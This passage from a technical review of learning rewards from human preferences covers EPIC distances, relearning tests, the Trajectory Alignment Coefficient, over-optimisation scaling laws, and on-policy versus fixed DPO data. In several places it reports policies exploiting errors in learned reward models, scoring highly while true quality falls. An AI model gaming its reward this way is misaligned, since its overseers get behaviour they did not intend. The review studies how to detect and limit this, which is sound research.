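Tien and colleagues found that a broad distribution can also mislead. They trained on the noisy expert trajectories, which were much like the mixture that exposed Mirage. They calculated EPIC distances between the learned and true rewards, first on these data and then on the behaviour of policies trained on the learned reward.

| Learned reward | Distance on the training data | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
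|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Labels with random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Information about the food withheld | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All relevant information | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training data, but further from it on the policy's behaviour. When the distances are converted back into correlations, the larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.91 on the training data to zero on the policy's behaviour, and the smaller network's fell from 0.89 to 0.28. The labelling errors produced a milder reversal in the Feeding task, averaged over three runs.

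The reversal did not occur when Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food. The reward learned without that information was already far from the true one on the training data, probably because the data included both full and empty spoons, which the network couldn't distinguish. EPIC can detect an error that affects behaviour in the data, but not one that appears only when the policy reaches situations the data doesn't cover.

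EPIC's main advantage was that it required no policy training. These reversals remove much of that advantage, because the distribution that matters most comes from the behaviour of a policy trained on the reward.

The theory contains the same condition. For a finite world, Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by maximising the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

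where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is a coverage coefficient. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. Even with perfect coverage, the bound is loose. If K and ‖R‖ are both 1 and γ is 0.99, a distance of 0.21 gives a limit of 336, although returns can't differ by more than 200 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The maze results are better evidence for EPIC than this bound.

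The adjustment for shaping can also introduce errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the adjustment evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the values are inaccurate. For example, drawing X′ at random may require the reward for a jump from one end of the maze to the other, which no trajectory contains.

Outside experiments, there is usually no true reward to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a very large set of human judgements, or comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. The second idea is risky if all the methods use the same data, since they may learn the same wrong feature.

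### Training a new policy

For a reward that people intend to reuse, relearning is the most direct test. Nobody has to choose a coverage distribution, because training on the learned reward determines which states the new policy visits. But training that policy can take a lot of time and hardware. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that one production-level policy for the racing game takes about ten days to train on a single high-end processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Training fifty relearners, the number McKinney and colleagues used per setting in HalfCheetah, would take about 500 days on that equipment.

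Developers also need a way to score the new policy. Synthetic experiments use the true reward, but there is no formula for good sportsmanship in a race, so developers typically ask expert judges. When Ma and colleagues had people who knew the game compare pairs of races, the judges agreed with each other 79% of the time. At that level of agreement, small differences between new policies would be hard to detect.

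If a policy trained on the learned reward performs poorly, the reward may be wrong, or the optimiser may have failed to maximise it. One can check by comparing that policy's return under the learned reward with the return of a policy already known to be good. If the good policy's return is higher, the optimiser missed better behaviour that the reward favours, as happened to Tien and colleagues with their largest HalfCheetah dataset. If it is lower, the reward is wrong, because it favours the worse policy.

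A relearner's success in one environment doesn't show that the learned reward will work in others. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two rewards for walking past a cliff. Both lead to the same route on firm ground, but on slippery ground only one leads the policy to walk further from the edge. In their maze experiment, they also moved the wall before training new policies. The policy trained on the reward learned from preferences still did well, with a true return of −5.0, while the one trained on the reward learned from demonstrations had a return of −22.7. The policy originally trained alongside the demonstration reward had a return of −5.4 in the original maze, so the problem couldn't be seen from that policy's performance.

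### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Many developers have people's preferences but no true reward, and can't afford to train a policy for every reward they want to check. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this situation. It compares a person's preferences between trajectories with the order of their returns under a reward function:

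(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1. The learned reward for Reacher had a test accuracy of 96.6%, so its coefficient on the same pairs would be 0.93. The coefficient therefore has the same weakness as held-out accuracy, because it depends just as much on which trajectories people compare.

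It can still reveal more than ordinary accuracy, because people can also compare gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would presumably rather stay parked. To match that preference, the return for a crash would have to be below −90. Comparisons of single outcomes can't show this, because a crash ranks last at both −50 and −90.

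In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that the success rate for choosing a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41% when participants saw the coefficient. The participants only had to choose between finished reward functions in a small test world.

### How many preferences are enough

Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to save training time. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions for a Gran Turismo driver, and the program trained policies on only the five with the highest coefficients. A model that reads race data and video then compared the resulting drivers, and its preferences went into the dataset for the next round. This model's preferences matched people's on 74% of pairs.

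Ma and colleagues later checked whether a reward with a higher coefficient led to a driver that the model preferred. The coefficient predicted this clearly better than guessing only once there were around 100 preferences. The original runs had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so they conclude that the filter had probably contributed little.

Chance alone would explain much of this. If a reward agrees with people 60% of the time, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 15 percentage points with ten comparisons and 5 points with a hundred. The figure of 100 comes from one game and one source of preferences, so it isn't a general threshold. The check may also be optimistic, because the 400 preferences to be predicted included those used to calculate the coefficient.

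A later study had better results with fewer comparisons. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, guided by 15 comparisons from an expert. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen the coefficient and 20% when they hadn't. With five or six people per group, the standard errors were about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The task was also easier than the Gran Turismo one, where the language model invented the reward terms as well as their weights.

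The 2026 paper also turns the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function. A pair that the reward gets badly wrong then has little influence on the fit, but it has a large influence under cross-entropy. Reducing that influence helps when the label is wrong. In Gran Turismo, drivers trained on the resulting reward averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 with cross-entropy. But when the badly misjudged pair is the one that shows an exploit, a developer would not want the fit to ignore it.

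Fitting a reward to agree with people didn't guarantee a good policy. In Reacher, with thousands of comparisons derived from each of several people's ratings, policies trained on the learned rewards had an average true return of −23 with Soft-TAC and −31 with cross-entropy, compared with −3.5 for the environment's own reward. If a reward was fitted by maximising the coefficient on a set of comparisons, a high coefficient on that same set is not independent evidence that the intended reward was recovered.

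### Benchmarks that a constant reward can pass

When a policy learns from fixed data, even excellent behaviour may not be evidence that the intended reward was recovered. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) replaced every reward in popular datasets for this kind of training with either zero or the dataset's average reward, neither of which contains any information about which behaviour is better. The table shows average true returns over three runs with one of the paper's algorithms.

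| Robot or task | Source of the data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Mediocre policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah | Mediocre policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah | Random policy | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| Maze | Trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 |

By one measure, training without reward information reduced performance by less than 20% in 12 of 17 datasets. This is easy to explain for expert data, because the algorithm simply imitates the data when every reward is zero. A learned reward that does well on one of these datasets may therefore be no better than a constant.

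Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline reinforcement learning can produce good behaviour even with random rewards or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They tested five algorithms on dozens of datasets, and attribute the effect to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. In their example, an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Trajectories that touch the lava end early, while those that reach the key can stay there. A pessimistic method gives a low value to anything that leads outside the data, so it favours the long trajectories and ends up at the key whatever the rewards are.

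This helps someone who wants only a safe policy, and it strengthens the case for keeping the policy close to a well-chosen dataset. It also means that broader data has a drawback. Li, Misra and colleagues point out that wider coverage allows a better policy when the reward is right, but makes the method more sensitive to a wrong reward.

They recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, and only an improvement over that control is evidence about the reward. Some of their data came from Meta-World, where OPRIDE got strong results with ten questions, so the same control would be useful there.

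Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that can't be solved with a constant reward, because they require behaviour that the data rarely or never show. Success on these tasks must therefore depend on the preferences. One dataset contained random movements of a cart with a pole attached, in which the pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps. A policy trained with a reward learned from preferences kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 steps. Another policy learned to circle a maze continuously from recordings of trips between random points, although no recording contained a full circuit.

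### Benchmarks for language-model rewards

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished questions from real users, which avoids overlap with the tests that developers later apply to the trained model.

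One study evaluated more than 100 reward models to check whether their benchmark scores predicted performance in use. The scores correlated strongly with performance in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model selects one. The benchmark was also helpful for PPO training, but choosing the model with the highest score could lead to very poor results. Performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different families of base models.

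The difference makes sense because best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and needs only a correct ranking of its answers, which is close to what the benchmark measures. PPO changes the model, and with it the answers that the reward model has to judge. The result also matters for McKinney and colleagues' hope that people could reuse a reward with a different kind of policy, because a reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor choice for training somebody else's model.

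Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. If the answers that a policy usually gives all have nearly the same score, training has little to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

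V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the scores over the initial policy's answers. The proof covers ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks three answers, with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and −1. The variance of the reward is 0.000025 for a policy that gives each of the first two answers half the time, and 0.57 for one that splits evenly between the first and third. By the formula, the minimum time for the first policy is about 28 times as long, although the reward model and its accuracy are the same. Razin and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable probability, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters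 agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward with a higher variance even produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

A policy can perform poorly even when the learned reward ranks everything correctly, because the scores may be too close together. The training record helps to distinguish this from a wrong reward. If the scores are too close, the learned and true rewards both rise slowly, whereas if the policy is exploiting an error in the learned reward, that reward rises while the true one stays low or falls. Seeing the difference requires judging the policy's answers during training, which a benchmark score can't replace.

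## Which responses to compare when training language models

For a language model, a trajectory is usually one response to a prompt. In a longer conversation it is the whole exchange, and the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for its later ones.

The composition of a preference dataset depends on which prompts developers collect, how much better one response is than the other, and whether the responses come from people, the current policy, an older version of it or another model. Comparisons are *on-policy* when the policy in training wrote both responses. As the policy learns, existing comparisons gradually stop being on-policy.

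Public datasets differ in all these respects. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes three helpfulness datasets. In Anthropic Helpful, people chose between two answers, and the preferred answers average 56 tokens. In HelpSteer3, several annotators graded the preferences, and the preferred answers average 389 tokens. UltraFeedback derives its preferences from ratings by GPT-4.

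### When the policy outgrows its reward model

Researchers saw the effects of distribution shift in language models early on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the person who wrote the post and various simpler methods, and paid labellers to compare them. They collected almost 65,000 comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far.

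To find out how far a policy could safely optimise a learned reward, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the original ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the reward model had limited capacity and was trained on comparisons from only a fairly narrow range of summaries.

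Measuring this effect in detail with human labels would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both rewards. The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

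Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The first term describes the initial improvement and the second the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20, and has fallen to 0.79 by the time it reaches 100.

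Noise in the learned reward doesn't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 4 above average then has an expected true reward 2 above average, so higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy leaving the distribution on which the reward model was trained. Their example is a dataset in which longer answers are always better. A reward model can learn this rule and still apply it to answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

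More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the true reward substantially, while training on the same data four times didn't change it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this experiment produced an explicit law for the size of the reward model but not for the size of the preference dataset.

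Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the initial policy, the true reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It is compatible with the guarantees of Song and colleagues, because those come from limiting how far the policy can move, which stopping early also does. But it gives no reason to think that a penalty leads the policy in a better direction.

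*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, also over-optimise. Gao and colleagues' formula fits the results well when GPT-4's judgements replace the true reward, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Smaller models relied more on length.

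### What fresh comparisons can correct

If the decline happens because the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data, new comparisons from the current policy should postpone it. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bai and co-authors at Anthropic to support periodically training new reward models on fresh human feedback, and then use their formula to estimate the benefit.

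Suppose training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, a single reward model gives a true reward of 0.79 at d = 10. Four reward models, each used for a distance of 2.5, give 6.3. The gain comes entirely from the β term. Fresh comparisons don't change the α term, which includes the losses from noise. The formula can't hold for very large k, since the predicted reward would then grow without limit. Gao and colleagues didn't test it with repeated retraining.

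By 2024, several groups had found that DPO also worked better with on-policy comparisons. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites extensive experiments by Tajwar and co-authors, who concluded that methods that sample from the current policy are generally preferable in practice. These results fit the third view, but they don't explain why a method with no special incentive to explore improves so quickly.

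### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Most theorems treat the coverage coefficient as fixed, but it changes with every update when the current policy generates the responses.

Their main theorem concerns DPO with policies defined by a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some choice of weights gives the target policy, which is the best policy under a KL penalty. It also assumes that every feature varies among the target policy's responses, and that coverage does not worsen too irregularly as the policy's weights move away from the target's.

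If their coverage coefficient is 10, a combination of features can have up to ten times as much variance among the target policy's responses as among the responses being compared. Variance matters because comparisons can't determine the weight of a feature that never varies, as with the robot that was upright in every segment.

In each round, the policy generates a batch of response pairs, people or a program label them, and DPO fits new weights to that batch alone. The squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by the batch size. A smaller error puts the new policy closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better. This lowers the coefficient, and the next batch of the same size gives a smaller error still.

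Suppose the initial error is 3 and the squared error after a round is 0.005 times the coefficient. The coefficient is exp(2 × error), the worst case the theory allows. The last column shows what happens if the initial policy generates every batch and the fit uses all of them.

| Batches labelled | Coefficient for the newest on-policy batch | Error with on-policy batches | Error with batches from the initial policy |
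|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

After the third batch, better coverage would help little, and further progress requires larger batches. The process can also fail to start if the batches are too small. With batches a sixth of the size, the bound on the error after the first round would be 3.5, which is higher than the initial error. The first batch therefore has to be large enough to contain some information about what the target policy does.

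Kim and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to the initial policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C is the initial coefficient and ε the desired error. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the weights. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the restricted method needs a million comparisons and on-policy DPO about 40,000, ignoring constants. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the best schedule has large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Christiano and colleagues also collected labels at the highest rate at the start, but then let the rate fall.

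Including a fixed set of comparisons can also help. In another version, half of the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a set designed before training to make the least certain prediction as certain as possible. This version needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the initial coverage. It supports the first view as well as the third, because a broad, well-chosen set replaces several rounds of on-policy data. But designing the set requires knowing which features matter, and the reward network never learned this in the Reacher and Itch Scratching experiments.

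### Better coverage or simply more labels

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small language model and labels from a larger reward model. In each of five rounds, the policy generated two new summaries per post. They also trained a second policy for five passes over the comparisons from the first round alone. Over five runs, the on-policy version did much better on average, while the second policy got worse after its first pass.

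This fits the theory, but the on-policy version also had five times as many labelled comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that new comparisons help where repeated ones don't, even when all come from the same policy. A fairer control would use five separate labelled batches from the initial policy, as in the last column of the table. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better coverage.

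In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three on-policy rounds raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the policy's answers against those of a reference model, with a correction for length. After one round, on-policy training had reached 39.8%, which is below the final result with fixed data. Training on fixed data also gave a slightly better score on a test of truthfulness.

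Both experiments used labels from a frozen reward model, which limits what they can show about correcting errors. If a policy finds a response that the labeller overrates, the labeller will overrate it in the next batch too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the learned preferences converge to the labeller's. On-policy comparisons can therefore correct errors in the policy's implicit reward, but not errors in the labeller. A policy that exploits the labeller is in the same situation as one trained on the frozen Atari rewards. Human labels on current responses could correct the labeller's errors, as long as people can see what is wrong.

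Repeated rounds can also undo the effect of a KL penalty. REBEL, another method in the chat experiment, penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. If two responses start out equally likely and one round makes the better one *e* times as likely as the other, its probability rises to 73%. Each further round multiplies the ratio by *e*, so after five rounds the probability is 99.3%. In the experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned kept improving and ended at 44.1%.

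### When another model's responses work better

Sun and colleagues found that some models learn more from fixed data. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback as the fixed data, had each model write its own responses to the same prompts, and used one preference model to label both sets. They then trained each model with DPO for two rounds, in every possible order. The table gives length-corrected percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

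| Responses compared | Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | Zephyr (7 billion) | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, always gained more from its own responses than from the fixed data. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the fixed data as from its own responses in the first round, but after that its own responses were much more useful. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did better with the fixed data in every round, though Phi-2's changes were all small.

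Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied responses, because its own seldom include a good one. Once it writes reasonably good answers, they suggest, it benefits more from high-quality comparisons close to what it already writes. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did and much less than the 12.7 points from the fixed data. After a first round on the fixed data, a second round added 12.5 points with Zephyr's own responses, 8.6 with Llama-3's and 3.0 with the fixed data.

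The theory of Kim and colleagues similarly suggests that if the initial policy almost never writes a good answer, a batch of its responses of practical size contains too little information to start the process. Responses from other models can then help the way expert demonstrations did in Montezuma's Revenge.

To check which data to train a model on, one can pair its responses with responses from the fixed dataset and count how often the preference model ranks the model's own response higher. This takes little compute. Llama-3 won 62% of these comparisons at the start and Phi-2 only 23%. Zephyr won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on the fixed data. Choosing fixed data when the win rate was below 50% and on-policy data when it was above would have been right in nearly every case in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a first round on its own responses, which won 58% of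 the comparisons but still gained more from the fixed data.

Training on fixed data and then on the model's own responses can be risky with methods other than DPO. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, training Llama-3 in this order reduced its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. They didn't see this collapse with DPO.

*CroCo* (2026), a paper on training models in several languages, reports a result more favourable to on-policy data. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from training on responses written by another model, aya-3B, whereas training on its own responses had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality. The Zephyr results suggest that this isn't a general rule, since Llama-3's responses were about as useful to Zephyr as Zephyr's own in the first round.

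### How good the two responses should be

Unlike a robot policy trained from scratch, a pretrained language model starts with fluent and often useful answers, so comparisons between two terrible responses should matter less. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this by collecting five responses to each prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and building datasets from different pairs. Before DPO, the model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.7%. These are its win rates after DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

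| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best of five | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred response made a difference of more than ten points, compared with about three for changing the rejected one. Pairs with a wider gap in quality usually also have a better preferred response, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of the preferred responses at a nearly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with identical preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

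They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, this policy is proportional to

π_ref × (π_w / π_l)^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the reference policy generated the rejected responses, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the policy reproduces the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve.

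That limit is less strict at the values of β people use in practice, often between 0.03 and 0.1. Suppose the reference policy and the rejected responses are split evenly between two kinds of answer, and 60% of the preferred responses are of the first kind. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the first kind 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the 60:40 ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the share becomes 98%. The policy can do better than its preferred responses if the first kind is better, but if the labellers only had a slight bias towards it, training amplifies that bias in the same way.

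Using the current policy only for the rejected responses doesn't give the full benefit of on-policy comparisons. Pan and colleagues show that with a small β, DPO becomes nearly the same as imitating the preferred responses when those stay fixed and the policy keeps writing the rejected ones. In their experiment, the two methods had win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. The automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips in the Atari experiments probably had a similar effect.

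A small share of on-policy responses still helped. When Pan and colleagues added enough to make up 10% of a dataset with good preferred responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor preferred responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. They didn't try larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

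Rejected responses can still matter for a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses directly, so good examples help even if the policy learns little about what to avoid. A reward model also needs comparisons in which the responses it overrates lose, and the experiment by Pan and colleagues doesn't test the effect of such comparisons.

The size of the gap also affects how much a pair contributes to training. If the reward model scores the preferred response u higher than the other, the correction is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(u)), which is 0.27 when u is 1 but only 0.007 when u is 5. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) therefore argues for clearer prompts, which raise the quality of the worst responses and leave fewer pairs that are too easy. But u is the model's own estimate of the gap. If the model wrongly scores the bad response 5 higher, the factor is 0.993,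 close to its maximum of 1. An obviously bad response that the reward model overrates is therefore still one of the most useful to compare.

The author of each response can become a misleading feature. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs in which an expert wrote 91% of the preferred responses and several models wrote the rejected ones. This provides excellent preferred responses, as Pan and colleagues recommend. But a reward for sounding like an expert would predict the label in 91% of the pairs, much as redness did for the larger cube, and guessing on the rest would bring its accuracy to about 95%. The remaining 9% of pairs, in which a model wrote the preferred response, are therefore disproportionately valuable, but adding pairs in which an expert's response loses would help more.

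### Using a reward model on a different dataset

The reward networks for robots usually started from random weights. A reward model for text starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and it can apply what it learned there to responses that nobody compared. The comparisons used to train the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues were all of Reddit summaries, but the model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, while the labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the correct version higher in 97.2% of cases.

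This knowledge makes gaps in the data less dangerous, but a reward model can still learn to reward the wrong features. The same reward model had learned to favour longer summaries. When labellers edited a summary to improve it and also made it shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Le and colleagues tested how well reward models transfer between datasets meant to measure the same thing. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on each of the three helpfulness datasets and measured each model's accuracy on all three.

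| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 had the highest accuracy on its own kind of data and the lowest on another kind. A developer who looked only at the diagonal of this table, which shows each model's accuracy on its own kind of data, would choose it and might then use it on short conversations, where it is right in only 61% of cases.

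Training a model on one dataset and testing it on another doesn't always reduce accuracy, so the best comparisons for a given use aren't necessarily the ones that most resemble it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a model trained on the much smaller RAIL dataset was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. But on RAIL, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 81.2%, compared with 91.1% for the model trained on RAIL.

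Le and colleagues mainly study what happens when the labels also come from a weaker judge, as they may when AI systems become too capable for people to evaluate. They trained a small reward model on correct labels, had it label other comparisons, and trained a larger model on those labels. On HelpSteer3, the larger model reached 75.7% accuracy, slightly better than the small model's 74.0%. On Anthropic Helpful, it reached 54.4%, not much better than guessing.

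The weak labels reduced accuracy less than the change of dataset did. Averaged over all the transfers, models trained with correct labels from another dataset were 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the target dataset. Replacing the correct labels with weak ones lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points.

A penalty on the reward model reduced the loss in many cases. During training, Le and colleagues penalised the model when its internal representation of each response moved away from the original language model's. This resembles the KL penalty on a policy, but it preserves what the reward model had learned before training on comparisons. With weak labels from HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with correct labels. It also improved the choice of the best of four answers by 2.2 points on average. With a different family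 of models, accuracy on the same transfer fell to 56.8%, below the small model's 59.4%. Nobody trained a policy on these rewards, so it isn't known whether the penalty also makes them harder to exploit.

On-policy comparisons would help with only part of this. They can supply responses unlike those a reward model has seen, but if the labellers of two datasets want different things, new responses judged by the first group won't teach the model what the second group prefers. Le and colleagues can't separate these causes, because prompts, responses and labelling rules all differ between the datasets. HelpSteer3's annotators could relabel the pairs in Anthropic Helpful to help separate them. If the model trained on HelpSteer3 agreed with the new labels much more often than with the old ones, the main problem would be the labelling rules, and collecting different responses would do little to solve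 it.
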